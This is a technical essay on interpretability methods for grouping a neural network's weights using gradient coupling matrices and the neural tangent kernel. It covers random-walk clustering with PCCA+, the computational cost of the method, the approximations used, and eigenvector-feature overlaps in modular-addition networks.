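Normalising the coupling removes this effect. Rescaling a weight divides its column of the Jacobian by a constant. This divides both the coupling and the square root that normalises it by the same constant, so the constant cancels. The normalised coupling between w1 and w2 is 2/√(1 × 4) = 1 before the change and 2/√(0.25 × 16) = 1 after it.

After normalisation, however, a weight that barely affects the outputs counts as much as one that affects them strongly, and a weight with zero slope everywhere has no defined coupling. The normalised matrix's nonzero eigenvalues also no longer match K's. On inputs a and b, they are 2 and 2 instead of 5 and 10.

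Rotations are harder to deal with. A rotation of weight space replaces the weights with new coordinates, each a mixture of the old ones, while preserving lengths and angles. If Q is the rotation, J becomes JQᵀ, and

```
K  →  J Qᵀ Q Jᵀ  =  K
G  →  Q G Qᵀ
```

A change of coordinates can leave the function and K unchanged but completely change the pattern of zeros in G. For the inputs a and b, suppose we replace w1 and v1 with p = (w1 + v1)/√2 and q = (w1 − v1)/√2. Then p and q have a coupling of −4 and diagonal entries of 5, so their normalised coupling is 0.8. Both also couple to w2 and v2, so no reordering will separate the matrix into two blocks.

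A rotation can also create blocks where there were none. Any G is diagonal in the basis of its eigenvectors, so every direction is a block by itself. The eigenvalues therefore can't be used to count the blocks in the original weights. Dong and colleagues note that a matrix's structure can change while its eigenvalues stay fixed.

*Fruit of Preterition* suggests that G may need "whitening" with the Fisher or Hessian matrix before its groups become visible. Whitening is another choice of coordinates, which rescales directions so that the reference matrix has the same value along each of them. For Gaussian outputs with variance one, the Fisher matrix is just G/N, so whitening G with it makes all the nonzero eigenvalues equal. If G has no zero eigenvalues, the result is a multiple of the identity matrix, and every weight would be its own block regardless of what the network had learned.

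### Are single weights the right coordinates?

The reason for grouping individual weights rather than mixtures of them has to come from outside G. One argument is that a nonlinearity such as ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so mixing the weights of two neurons gives coordinates that no longer correspond to anything the network computes as a unit. The row-shaped blocks that Dong and colleagues explain result from this architecture.

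Another argument comes from training. Plain gradient descent has no preferred axes, because rotating the weights just rotates its path. But Adam, the most widely used optimiser for language models, divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradients, so training in rotated coordinates would lead somewhere else. The trained network may therefore be organised along the original axes.

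Both arguments are weaker for single weights than for larger units. The architecture distinguishes neurons and heads, but the weights within a head can change in many ways without affecting what the head computes. In the basic form of attention, a head compares positions using only the product of its query and key matrices, so applying a transformation to one matrix and its inverse to the other leaves the head's output unchanged. This is consistent with the Hessian for the query and key weights having one block per head rather than one per row.

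Evidence from optimisers supports the same conclusion. *Adam-mini* (2024) replaces Adam's separate learning rate for every weight with one rate per block. Each head is a block for queries and keys, and each neuron is a block elsewhere. Zhang reports that it closely matched a standard version of Adam on models with 39 million to 1 billion weights, while using half the memory for the optimiser's records. Most of the differences in Adam's learning rates within a block were therefore unnecessary for training well. This doesn't show that the two optimisers produce networks with the same internal organisation.

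Treating weights separately can even make optimization harder. *Why Transformers Need Adam* (2024) applied Adam's scaling to three blocks of an artificial quadratic problem and measured each block's condition number, the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest. Gradient descent converges more slowly when this ratio is higher. The scaling multiplied it by about 7 in one block and about 19 in each of the other two. The paper leaves open whether the blocks in real transformers have a structure that suits Adam better.

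The newer optimiser Muon further weakens the argument from training. For a weight matrix with accumulated gradient M, its update is proportional to (MMᵀ)^(−1/2)·M. Rotating the matrix's input or output coordinates rotates this update in the same way, so Muon has no preferred axes within a matrix. For networks trained with Muon, the nonlinearities are the main remaining reason to single out particular coordinates.

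So whether it makes sense to group individual weights depends on what they connect. A weight between two ReLU neurons, or between a pixel and a neuron, connects two things that the architecture or the data already distinguishes, so grouping such weights is reasonable. A weight inside an attention head's query matrix doesn't connect two such things, and a block that includes only some of those weights may disappear under a change of coordinates that doesn't affect what the head computes.

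## How are groups of weights extracted from the matrix, and at what cost?

The blocks in the four-weight network are easy to see because the tables list its weights path by path. A trained network's weights aren't ordered this way, so finding its blocks is a clustering problem with an unknown number of groups.

*Coarse-Graining the Tangent Kernel*, one of the 2026 notes on Fruit of Preterition, proposes a procedure for extracting groups of weights. It turns the couplings into a random walk over the weights, takes the number of groups from the walk's eigenvalues, and gives each weight a graded membership in every group. The notes respond to *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026), a research agenda for finding natural scales at which to describe a network. One suggestion there is to keep only the eigenvectors of K with the largest eigenvalues and repeat the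 kernel regression, which gives a simpler approximation to the learned function. The notes instead look for groups and use a gap in the eigenvalues to set the level of detail.

The notes report no experiment testing the proposal, and no published experiment seems to have run the full procedure on a trained network. On *Notes*, the blog's index page, the author calls such posts rough and provisional and says that the language model Claude writes them up from drafts. The four-weight network is small enough to check each step by hand.

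### From couplings to a random walk

The procedure starts with the normalised couplings, A, and rescales them twice:

```
A_pq = |G_pq| / √(G_pp · G_qq)
B_pq = A_pq / (a_p · a_q)^α        where a_p = Σ_q A_pq
M_pq = B_pq / b_p                  where b_p = Σ_q B_pq
```

Each row of M adds up to 1, so M_pq can serve as the probability that a walker at weight p steps to weight q next. The walker is more likely to step between strongly coupled weights, and it rarely leaves a tightly coupled group. The absolute value is necessary because probabilities can't be negative, but it also means that two weights with exactly opposite effects count as close.

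This construction is a diffusion map. Coifman and Lafon (2006), in *Diffusion maps*, showed that the eigenfunctions of such a walk give coordinates that describe the shape of a complicated dataset. The exponent α controls a correction for density. When points are sampled from a smooth surface, α = 1 removes the effect of uneven sampling, leaving only the effect of the surface's shape. This argument is weaker for weights, which are not samples from a surface, but α = 1 still reduces the influence of weights that couple to many others.

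On the inputs a, b and c, the normalised coupling is 1 within each path and 0.5 between the paths. Every row of A adds up to 3, so α makes no difference, and the walk is

```
M =         w1    w2    v1    v2
      w1 ( 1/3   1/3   1/6   1/6 )
      w2 ( 1/3   1/3   1/6   1/6 )
      v1 ( 1/6   1/6   1/3   1/3 )
      v2 ( 1/6   1/6   1/3   1/3 )
```

A walker in either path stays in that path with probability 2/3 at each step.

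### Counting the groups

The largest eigenvalue of a random walk is always 1. If the weights fall into m groups with no couplings between them, each group has its own separate walk and contributes one eigenvalue of 1. Weak couplings between the groups push m − 1 of these eigenvalues slightly below 1. The number of groups is then the number of eigenvalues before the first large gap.

Without input c, the walk in the four-weight network has eigenvalues 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the two eigenvalues of 1 correctly indicate two groups. With c, the eigenvalues are 1, 1/3, 0 and 0. The notes convert an eigenvalue λ into a timescale of −1/ln λ steps, which is how long it takes for the walker's position to stop depending on the group it started in. For λ = 1/3 this is 0.9 steps, so the dependence disappears almost immediately.

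The largest gap in the second list comes after the first eigenvalue, which suggests one group. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) explicitly applies this largest-gap rule to a similar random walk, built from connection weights instead of gradients. Counting every nonzero eigenvalue would give two groups. The paths are independent in both cases. Adding the input d = (1, −1) to the other three brings back the eigenvalues 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the count can depend on the dataset even when the network stays the same.

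The problem gets worse with more groups. Suppose there are m groups of equal size, with normalised coupling 1 inside each and r between them. The second eigenvalue is then

```
λ₂ = (1 − r) / (1 + (m − 1)·r)
```

For two groups and r = 0.5 this is 1/3, as before. For 100 groups and r = 0.1 it is 0.08, because a walker can step into 99 other groups and the weak couplings add up. The eigenvalue 0.08 appears 99 times and all later ones are zero, so in this idealised case the small drop from 0.08 to zero still marks the right number of groups, but noise in a real network could easily hide it. Keeping only each weight's strongest couplings would remove much of the background, but the researcher would have to choose how many to keep, which affects the number of groups.

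*Computing reaction rates in bio-molecular systems using discrete macro-states* (2013) lists two main drawbacks of this family of methods, which is also used on molecules. The relevant eigenvalues are hard to identify when the spectrum has no significant gap, and the eigenvectors are hard to calculate accurately when many eigenvalues lie very close to 1. A large network could have either problem. A weight that couples to almost nothing would also add an eigenvalue near 1 and count as a group by itself.

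The groups of weights and the groups of inputs need to be counted separately, each from the eigenvalues of its own walk. The notes infer the same number of groups for both because K and G have the same nonzero eigenvalues. They say that normalisation disturbs this match but that the leading gap should survive mostly intact. It doesn't survive on the inputs c and d. K and G both have the nonzero eigenvalues 10 and 20 there, but the walk over weights has eigenvalues 1, 1, 0 and 0, whereas the walk over inputs has 1 and 0.5. The weights therefore separate completely, while the inputs don't.

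### Assigning memberships

Once the number of groups is fixed at m, the procedure uses each weight's entries in the first m eigenvectors as its coordinates. If the groups are completely separate, all the weights in a group land on the same point, and the m points are the corners of a simplex, which is a line segment for two groups, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four. Weak coupling between groups scatters the weights slightly around their corners, and weights that belong partly to several groups lie between the corners.

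Robust Perron cluster cluster analysis, or PCCA+, handles this. Deuflhard and Weber developed it in *Robust Perron Cluster Analysis in Conformation Dynamics* to find the shapes in which a molecule stays for a long time. An earlier version assigned points to groups by the signs of their eigenvector entries. According to *Coarse-graining with PCCA+*, a guide to the deeptime software library, those assignments are unstable when entries are close to zero, because a tiny error can flip a sign. PCCA+ instead locates the corners and expresses every point as a mixture of them. The proportions are the point's memberships, which are never negative and add up to 1.

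For two groups there is a closed formula, which Donati (2024), in *Fuzzy clustering by PCCA+*, derives from these two conditions. If ψ is the second eigenvector, then

```
membership of p in one group    =  (ψ_p − min ψ) / (max ψ − min ψ)
membership of p in the other    =  (max ψ − ψ_p) / (max ψ − min ψ)
```

In the four-weight network with inputs a, b and c, ψ is (1, 1, −1, −1). The memberships are exactly 1 and 0, so PCCA+ assigns w1 and w2 entirely to one group and v1 and v2 entirely to the other.

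That answer is right, but its certainty is misleading. According to the notes, soft memberships become a true partition precisely when the groups are cleanly separated, yet here they do so with a second eigenvalue of only 1/3. The formula guarantees that at least one weight has membership 1 in each group, however weak the separation, so crisp memberships are not evidence that the groups are well separated.

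Memberships are more informative about weights that two groups share. Suppose the four-weight network has a fifth weight, u = 1, that multiplies its whole output:

```
f(x) = u · (w2·w1·x1 + v2·v1·x2)
```

The slope with respect to u is 2 on input a and 3 on input b. The normalised coupling of u is 0.55 with each weight in the first path and 0.83 with each weight in the second, while the paths still have no coupling with each other. With α = 0, the walk has eigenvalues 1 and 0.75, and the rest are zero. PCCA+ gives u a membership of 0.38 in the first path's group and 0.62 in the second's, and the other four weights have memberships of 0 or 1. This fits the role of u, which affects both paths' contributions to the output.

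With more than two groups, the eigenvectors no longer determine the memberships uniquely. Donati points out that infinitely many solutions satisfy the conditions, and that choosing one requires an objective to optimise. A simple way to begin, described in the notes, is to use the point farthest from the origin as the first corner, then repeatedly add the point that makes the simplex largest. According to the notes, this leaves very little to tune. But each corner is a single extreme weight, so one outlier among millions can define a group.

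The last step averages the walk over the groups to get a smaller walk between groups. For the four weights and inputs a, b and c, the smaller walk stays in the same group at each step with probability 2/3. Its eigenvalues are 1 and 1/3, so it preserves the part of the spectrum that PCCA+ used. The author suggests repeating the whole procedure on the smaller walk to build a hierarchy of groups.

A good clustering algorithm doesn't help if similar gradients are the wrong basis for grouping. According to the notes, turning a static matrix into a random walk is a modelling choice, because nothing in the network moves from weight to weight. An earlier note on Fruit of Preterition proposes a first test on a network trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around, like the hours on a clock). Such networks are known to use separate circuits for different frequencies, and the author says a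 method that can't separate those circuits isn't ready for harder problems.

In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, Mayner started with networks whose weight matrices another method had already split into simple pieces, and compared ways to cluster those pieces into mechanisms while keeping everything else fixed. Mayner had predicted that similarity of output gradients, measured with the Fisher matrix, would recover the known mechanisms best, but grouping pieces that matter on the same inputs did better. The experiment clustered larger pieces instead of single weights and didn't use the random walk, so it gives some reason to doubt the choice of similarity measure, but less reason to doubt the rest of the procedure.

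### A separate matrix for each context

According to the notes, G will probably look less orderly than K, perhaps because it pools different contexts. The fifth weight, u, shows how this could happen. On input a, u acts together with w1 and w2, and on input b with v1 and v2. The pooled matrix couples u to all four, which connects two otherwise separate groups.

The notes cluster the inputs with K to choose contexts for a test, then propose running the random walk and PCCA+ on each context's coupling matrix. If the conjecture is right, each context's matrix should have a clearer gap and crisper memberships than the pooled matrix. Otherwise, the disorder comes from the network itself. A group of weights that appears in every context would be one the network always uses, while a group that appears in only one would be specific to that context.

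The test for clearer structure has a serious weakness, because a context that is too narrow can pass it while merging all the active weights, those with nonzero slopes, into one group. Suppose the context has one input and one output. The coupling matrix then comes from a single gradient, so its rank is 1 and every normalised coupling between active weights is 1. For n active weights, every entry of M is therefore 1/n, and the eigenvalues are 1 followed by n − 1 zeros. This is the clearest gap a random walk can have, and it indicates a single group. In the five-weight network, conditioning on a alone gives the right group, {w1, w2, u}, but it would have grouped these three weights whatever their roles were.

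More inputs or outputs raise the limit but do not remove it. In a context with n inputs and C outputs, the coupling matrix has rank at most nC, and it can reveal at most nC mutually uncoupled groups. This is because active weights from different groups have nonzero, orthogonal columns in the Jacobian, and an nC-dimensional space can contain at most nC such columns. Finding 50 separate groups in one context therefore requires at least 50 Jacobian rows, and far more for reliable estimates.

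Choosing the contexts with K makes the problem worse, because clustering with K groups inputs that have similar gradients, and a set of nearly parallel gradients is close to rank 1. The normalised kernel entries are 0 for a and b, 0.58 for a and c, and 0.82 for b and c, so clustering into two contexts would therefore give {a} and {b, c}. The two paths are completely independent, but conditioning on the second context makes them harder to separate: their normalised coupling is 0.71, compared with 0.5 in the pooled matrix, and the second eigenvalue of the walk falls from 0.33 to 0.17.

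For a fair comparison, the random control subsets should therefore be the same size as the context and have gradients about as similar to each other as the context's. One measure of this similarity is the effective number of directions in K, which is the square of the sum of its eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. It is 1.5 for the three inputs together and 1.2 for {b, c}.

Computing G separately for each context may also miss directions that distinguish one cluster of inputs from another. *Efficient Analysis of the Distilled Neural Tangent Kernel* (2026) reports a significant gap between the gradient directions that individual clusters span and those that the kernel needs for correct predictions. The goal there was to compress the kernel, not to find groups of weights, but context-specific versions of G would lack the same directions.

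The author raises some of these difficulties, including that the number of contexts is another choice of scale. The author suggests varying that number and watching how the groups split and merge. This would show how stable the groups are, but it would also produce increasingly narrow contexts, whose matrices would merge the active weights for the reason given above.

### The cost of storing and multiplying

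The procedure needs individual entries of G, but for a large network G has far too many. The table uses the same example as Lin's calculation, with 1,000 inputs, 100 outputs, 100 million weights and four bytes per number.

| Matrix | Size | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian J | 100,000 × 100 million | 40,000 GB |
| Coupling matrix G | 100 million × 100 million | 40 million GB |
| Kernel K, all outputs | 100,000 × 100,000 | 40 GB |
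| Kernel K, one output | 1,000 × 1,000 | 0.004 GB |

G would fit in 40 GB only for a network, or part of one, with up to about 100,000 weights. Time is also a limit. According to *Efficient Analysis of the Distilled Neural Tangent Kernel*, the time needed for spectral clustering grows with the cube of the number of items, mainly because it has to compute eigenvectors, so doubling the number of weights makes the calculation take eight times as long.

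K is much smaller than G, but computing it is still expensive. The obvious method is to compute J and multiply it by its transpose. PyTorch's *Neural Tangent Kernels*, a tutorial for a widely used machine learning library, compares this with a method that multiplies K by one vector at a time. Leaving out constant factors, the costs are

```
via the Jacobian:          N·C·F + N²·C²·P
via products with K:       N²·C·F
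```

where F is the cost of one forward pass, meaning one run of the network on one input. If a forward pass uses each weight once, F is about P, and in the example the totals are roughly 10^18 and 10^16 operations. The second method saves a factor of 100, the number of outputs. The comparison changes in convolutional networks, which reuse the same weights many times across an image, because a forward pass is then expensive relative to the number of weights.

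*Fast Finite Width Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022) describes another method, structured derivatives, which uses regularities in each layer's derivatives. It almost always ran faster than products with K and handled networks up to eight times wider before running out of memory. Neural Tangents' *nt.empirical* includes all these methods. Its documentation recommends trying structured derivatives, but the Jacobian method remains the default because it is simpler and less likely to contain bugs.

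### Finding eigenvectors without building the matrix

The largest eigenvalues of K or G and their eigenvectors can be found without storing either matrix, using two operations in automatic differentiation software. A Jacobian-vector product takes a direction v in weight space and returns Jv, the first-order change in every output. The software computes it by carrying the change forward through the network along with the ordinary signals. A vector-Jacobian product takes a vector u, with one number for every output, and returns Jᵀu, the sum of the outputs' gradients after each is multiplied by its number in u. This is ordinary backpropagation. Each operation takes a small multiple of the computation needed for a forward pass over the dataset.

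One after the other, they multiply a vector by G:

```
G v = Jᵀ (J v)
```

For inputs a and b, let v = (1, 0, 0, 0), which changes only w1. The first product gives (1, 0), because changing w1 affects only the output on a. The second product gives (1, 2, 0, 0), the first column of G. For 100 million weights, the resulting vector takes 0.4 GB. Doing the two multiplications in the opposite order multiplies a vector by K, and Neural Tangents has a function for this.

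Lanczos iteration uses matrix-vector products to find eigenvalues. It starts with a random vector of length one, multiplies it by the matrix, and removes the part of the result that points along vectors it already has. It then scales the remainder to length one to get the next vector. After k steps, it has k perpendicular vectors and a k × k matrix T that describes how the large matrix acts on them. The largest eigenvalues of T are usually close to those of the large matrix after far fewer steps than the large matrix has rows.

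For inputs a and b, K has 5 and 10 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Starting with (1, 1)/√2, the product with K is (5, 10)/√2. Its component along the starting vector is 7.5, and removing it leaves (−2.5, 2.5)/√2, which has length 2.5. The second vector is therefore (−1, 1)/√2, and

```
T = ( 7.5   2.5 )
    ( 2.5   7.5 )
```

has eigenvalues 10 and 5, exactly those of K. In this tiny example two steps recover the whole spectrum. In a network with thousands of inputs, 50 or 100 steps may be enough for the top few eigenvalues, and small or closely spaced ones take longer.

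It is cheaper to run the iteration on K than on G. In the large example, 100 vectors take 40 MB on the data side and 40 GB on the weight side. The weight directions follow from the data directions, since the singular value decomposition gives

```
p_k = Jᵀ d_k / s_k
```

where s_k is the square root of the eigenvalue. Each direction therefore costs one more vector-Jacobian product. For the eigenvalue 10 in the four-weight network, d is (0, 1), Jᵀd is (0, 0, 3, 1), and dividing by √10 gives the weight direction found earlier. When s_k is small, the division magnifies any error in d_k, so the formula is most reliable for the leading directions.

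Lanczos iteration can undercount groups when it starts from a single vector. In exact arithmetic, it can then find only one direction for each distinct eigenvalue, because every vector it builds has the same mixture of directions within a repeated eigenvalue's space. Without input c, the walk on the four-weight network has the eigenvalue 1 twice, but the iteration would find it only once, giving a count of one group instead of two. Block versions, which start from several vectors at once, avoid this if there are at least as many starting vectors as groups.

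A more basic obstacle to running the whole pipeline this way is that the shortcut relies on G being a product of J with itself, and taking absolute values destroys that property. The largest eigenvalues of G can be computed for large networks, but the eigenvalues of the walk M cannot. The earlier Fruit of Preterition note asks whether random sketching or matrix-free methods could find spectral gaps in these matrices without building them. They can for G, within the limits above, but the later proposal uses M to count groups.

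Squaring each normalised coupling would be one way around this. It also removes the signs, and a product with the squared matrix can be written in terms of J. Let ĵ_p be the column of J for weight p, scaled to length one. Then

```
Σ_q (ĵ_p · ĵ_q)² · v_q  =  ĵ_pᵀ · ( Σ_q v_q · ĵ_q · ĵ_qᵀ ) · ĵ_p
```

The matrix in brackets is only as large as K. Squaring also reduces weak couplings relative to strong ones. On a, b and c, it lowers the coupling between the paths from 0.5 to 0.25 and raises the second eigenvalue from 0.33 to 0.6. Squaring still requires the columns of J, so it would be practical only if J had far fewer rows.

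### What the approximations discard

Most practical methods reduce the problem before clustering. The following table gives their memory needs for the same example, assuming the 100 million weights form 100 layers of 1,000 × 1,000.

| Approximation | What it discards | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| One layer at a time | All couplings between layers | 400 GB for a layer's part of J, 4,000 GB for its part of G |
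| Summed outputs | Differences between outputs | 400 GB for J, 0.004 GB for K |
| Random projection to 1,000 rows | Exact values of the couplings | 400 GB for the reduced J |
| Kronecker factors | Couplings between layers, and how input correlations change with context | 0.8 GB for all layers |

Restricting the calculation to one layer keeps every coupling within that layer exact. K is a sum of one kernel per layer, so it can be restricted in the same way, and Lin uses layerwise kernels to locate features. But the restriction discards couplings between layers, which can hide groups of weights that span them. In the four-weight network, w1 and v1 form the first layer, and on inputs a and b their part of G is diagonal, with entries 1 and 9. The second layer's part is also diagonal. Each path runs through both layers, so neither path is visible in either matrix.

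Mohamadi, Bae and Sutherland (2022), in *A Fast, Well-Founded Approximation to the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel*, sum a network's outputs into a single output, divide it by the square root of the number of outputs, and use the gradient of the result. For the CIFAR-10 image dataset, this reduces K from over 1.8 terabytes to about 18 gigabytes. They proved that for randomly initialised networks of width n, the relative error of the approximation shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The proof doesn't cover trained networks, and in their experiments the difference between the approximate and full kernels increased during training. Yet the predictions from kernel regression with the two kernels became more similar, and were almost the same after 50 passes through the data. Mohamadi and colleagues had no explanation for this.

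Similar predictions don't imply similar blocks, because summation can create couplings between weights that affect entirely different outputs, as it does for the two paths of the four-weight network. Summation also reduces the number of rows, which reduces the number of groups the matrix can show.

Random projection replaces the rows of J with a smaller number of random mixtures. Each new row is the gradient of a sum of all the outputs on all the inputs, with a random plus or minus sign for each term, so it takes one backward pass over the dataset. The products between different original rows tend to cancel, leaving an approximation of G. In the four-weight network, the gradients at c and d are the sum and the difference of the gradients at a and b. Dividing them by √2 and using them in place of the gradients at a and b gives a random projection with an ideal draw of signs, which reproduces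 G exactly. With an unlucky draw that gave two sums, every normalised coupling would be 1.

With r random rows, the error in the normalised coupling of two uncoupled weights is typically about 1/√r. The errors are equally likely to be positive or negative, but taking absolute values makes them all positive, which adds a background averaging about 0.025 for 1,000 rows. By the formula for equal groups, this background would reduce the second eigenvalue for 100 perfectly separate groups from 1 to about 0.28. Random projection is therefore more reliable for finding strongly coupled pairs than for counting groups. It can also compress the columns of J, which approximately preserves K but mixes the weights together, so recovering the weight directions requires the original network.

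Kronecker factors save far more memory. In a fully connected layer, the slope of an output with respect to one weight is the signal entering the weight times the output's sensitivity to the neuron that the weight feeds. The coupling between two weights is therefore an average of four factors, two entering signals and two sensitivities. The approximation averages the signals and the sensitivities separately and multiplies the two averages:

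```
average( x_i · x_k · g_j · g_l )  ≈  average( x_i · x_k ) · average( g_j · g_l )
```

Here x_i and x_k are the entering signals, and g_j and g_l are the sensitivities. Optimisation methods such as K-FAC use this factorisation to approximate the Fisher matrix, and they usually also ignore couplings between layers. For a layer of 1,000 × 1,000 weights, the factorisation replaces a trillion couplings with two tables of a million numbers each.

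The approximation can fail when a neuron matters only for some inputs. Suppose two signals enter a neuron, with values (1, 1) on one input and (1, −1) on another, and the neuron affects the output only on the first. The two weights have identical slopes on the first input and zero slopes on the second, so their normalised coupling is 1. But the product of the signals averages to zero over both inputs, so the Kronecker approximation gives a coupling of 0. The approximation is therefore poorly suited to the notes' conjecture, which is about couplings that exist in one context and not in another. Computing the factors separately for each context would help, as long as the contexts separate the inputs on which the neuron matters from the rest.

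If the groups are already known, measuring each group's sensitivity takes much less computation and doesn't require couplings. *Kernelized Parameter Sensitivity Atlases for Amortized Conditional Interpretability* (2026) divides the weights into groups in advance and records each group's share of the squared gradient for every input. On input c, the first path of the four-weight network has a share of 5/15 and the second has 10/15. The method stores only one number per group for each input, and these numbers show which groups the output is most sensitive to in each context. But they can't show whether the weights in a group belong together, because they depend only on the diagonal of G.

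## Do the kernel's eigenvectors match the features a network uses?

K is far smaller than G, and each of its eigenvectors has a matching direction in the weights. If the leading eigenvectors match features that a network uses, those directions might identify the weights behind each feature. Lin tested for such a match in two small networks trained on modular addition, where other researchers had already worked out the features, and in a small pretrained language model.

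### How an eigenvector can represent a feature

A feature is a property of the input that a network responds to, such as whether a picture contains an edge. Its values on a dataset form a list with one number for each input. An eigenvector of K for a single output is also a list with one number for each input, so a researcher can check how similar the two lists are. An eigenvector d can score inputs outside the dataset too:

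```
score(x) = Σ_i d_i · K(x_i, x)
```

On an input from the dataset, this gives the eigenvalue times that input's entry in d.

Lin's per-class kernels, of which there is one for each output, have eigenvectors with one entry per input. An eigenvector of the flattened kernel has one entry for each pair of an input and an output, so 841 inputs and 29 outputs give 24,389 entries. A layerwise kernel uses only the gradients for one weight matrix, so it shows how much that matrix contributes to each pattern.

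Matching eigenvectors to features one by one often fails, because eigenvectors with nearly equal eigenvalues can mix freely. Lin therefore compares whole sets of them. Let the u_i be the eigenvectors in a set, and let the v_j be perpendicular vectors of length one that span the features. Then

```
overlap = Σ_i Σ_j (u_i · v_j)²
```

equals the number of v_j if combinations of the eigenvectors can reproduce every feature. For random vectors it is about the number of u_i times the number of v_j, divided by the number of inputs.

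### Modular addition with waves

In modular addition, a network receives two numbers, a and b, and outputs the remainder of a + b after division by p. Lin used p = 29, which gives 841 possible pairs. For example, the correct output for 20 and 15 is 6. The first network is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a fully connected network, with 512 hidden neurons. Each input number is encoded as a list of 29 digits, all 0 except for a single 1. Each hidden neuron adds up its incoming signals and squares the result.

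Such a network can solve the task with waves, as Gromov showed in *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023). Let ω be 2πk/29, where the frequency k runs from 1 to 14. A neuron whose incoming weights follow waves at this frequency computes

```
( cos(ωa + φ) + cos(ωb + ψ) )²
    =  cos(ω(a+b) + φ+ψ)  +  cos(ω(a−b) + φ−ψ)
       +  ½·cos(2ωa + 2φ)  +  ½·cos(2ωb + 2ψ)  +  1
```

The phases φ and ψ shift the waves and differ from neuron to neuron. If the neuron's weight to output c is cos(ωc + φ + ψ), adding up many neurons with different phases cancels every term except a multiple of cos(ω(a + b − c)). The sum of this cosine over the 14 frequencies is 14 for the correct answer and −0.5 for every other answer.

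Networks trained on this task often get all their training pairs right long before they do well on new pairs. This delayed, sudden rise in accuracy on new pairs is called grokking. In the MLP, it happened after about 90 passes through the training data.

### Two groups of 56 eigenvectors

After training, the MLP's kernel has two groups of 56 eigenvectors, and the eigenvalues drop sharply after each group. These sizes fit the Fourier solution, which has 14 cosines and 14 sines for each of a, b, a + b and a − b.

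The group with the larger eigenvalues matches the waves in a and b. Its overlap with the waves in a is 27.54 out of 28, compared with 0.13 for the waves in a + b. The other group matches the waves in a + b and a − b. Its overlap is 26.53 with the waves in a + b and 0.27 with the waves in a. Random vectors have an overlap of about 1.8, close to the expected 56 × 28/841.

These high scores show that one group of eigenvectors depends on a or b alone and the other on their sum or difference alone. They don't show that the eigenvectors are related to waves in particular, because the 28 waves in a can be combined to make any function of a that averages to zero. A set of yes-or-no features such as "a is 7", with their averages subtracted, would therefore get exactly the same score.

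The waves in a − b are the most informative, because a network that has learned the task must depend on a + b but doesn't need a − b. Squaring produces both kinds of wave with equal strength. For the second layer of weights, K is the inner product of the hidden neurons' activations on two inputs, so both kinds appear in it. The a − b waves are therefore evidence that the network uses this particular mechanism, not just that it gets the right answers.

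Lin also separated the individual waves by rotating the eigenvectors within each group. For the group that depends on a or b, the method measures how much each direction changes when a increases by one, then sorts the directions from smoothest to roughest. The waves in b don't change, and low-frequency waves in a change less than high-frequency ones. Repeating this with b for the smoothest half gives directions that match the waves one to one. The method works slightly worse for sums and differences, because a few waves of each kind are about equally smooth.

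Another experiment started with a random input and adjusted it to increase the score of one of these rotated directions. For a direction matching a wave of frequency k in b, the adjusted input had k peaks in the part that represents b. This might help a researcher interpret a direction without already knowing which feature it matches, although the rotation here used the task's known symmetry.

### Eigenvectors that precede training

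The group that depends on a or b alone already exists when the weights are random. Lin explains this with a formula for the first-layer part of K, which contains the factor x·x′. Because of how the numbers are encoded, this factor counts how many of the two numbers a pair of inputs share (0, 1 or 2).

In a very wide network with independent random weights, the rest of the first-layer formula is on average proportional to the same count, so K is proportional to its square. Up to a constant factor, K is therefore 4 between an input and itself, 1 between inputs that share one number, and 0 otherwise. The eigenvalues follow by direct calculation:

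| Eigenvectors | How many | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 60 |
| Depend on a alone or b alone | 56 | 31 |
| All others | 784 | 2 |

When the random weights are drawn from a bell-shaped distribution, the second layer adds the same pattern and a constant. The 56 eigenvalues are therefore already 15.5 times as large as the other 784 before training.

Lin suggests that analysing the starting kernel could perhaps have predicted that the network would use Fourier features. This reading seems too favourable, because the 56 eigenvectors come from the way the numbers enter the network and from the use of every pair of them. The same network would start with the same 56 even if it were given random answers to learn. A large gap in the eigenvalues and a nearly perfect overlap therefore need the untrained network as a control, as blocks in G do.

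The group for sums and differences passes this test. Its sharp drop in eigenvalues appears at about the time of grokking, and the same happened for p = 19, 23 and 31. The eigenvectors change more gradually, so they mark the jump in accuracy less clearly than the eigenvalues do. They began to line up with the sum and difference waves well before the jump and continued afterwards, changing fastest near the onset of grokking.

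### A transformer with two frequencies

A one-layer transformer is a stricter test, because it uses only a few frequencies. Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out its algorithm in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). The network turns a and b into waves at those frequencies, combines them into waves in a + b, and compares these with every possible answer. The frequencies depend on the random seed.

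The table compares the leading eigenvectors of each layerwise kernel with two kinds of feature. Input waves have the form cos(ωa) + cos(ωb), and answer waves have the form cos(ω(a + b)), each with matching sines. The frequencies in Lin's main run were k = 1 and k = 12, so there are four features of each kind, a cosine and a sine at each frequency. The highest possible overlap is 4, and random vectors score between 0.10 and 0.16.

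| Weights | Eigenvectors | Input waves | Answer waves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention (value and output) | first 5 | 3.86 | 0.12 |
| MLP input | first 5 | 3.89 | 0.05 |
| MLP output | first 5 | 3.90 | 0.02 |
| MLP output | next 4 | 0.02 | 3.94 |
| Unembedding | first 5 | 0.02 | 3.97 |
| Unembedding | next 4 | 3.92 | 0.00 |

The unembedding is the last weight matrix, which turns the network's internal state into a score for each answer. The fifth eigenvector in the leading sets is probably close to a constant.

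These results are better evidence of learned features than the MLP's, because an untrained network has no reason to favour frequencies 1 and 12 over the other twelve. Lin repeated the analysis with four more seeds, stopping each run after 4,000 passes through the training data:

| Frequencies used | Accuracy on new pairs | MLP input: overlap with input waves | Unembedding: overlap with answer waves |
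|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 3.82 of 4 | 3.94 of 4 |
| 3 | 91.9% | 4.63 of 6 | 4.26 of 6 |
| 4 | 96.9% | 7.34 of 8 | 6.41 of 8 |
| 4 | 67.0% | 5.45 of 8 | 4.36 of 8 |

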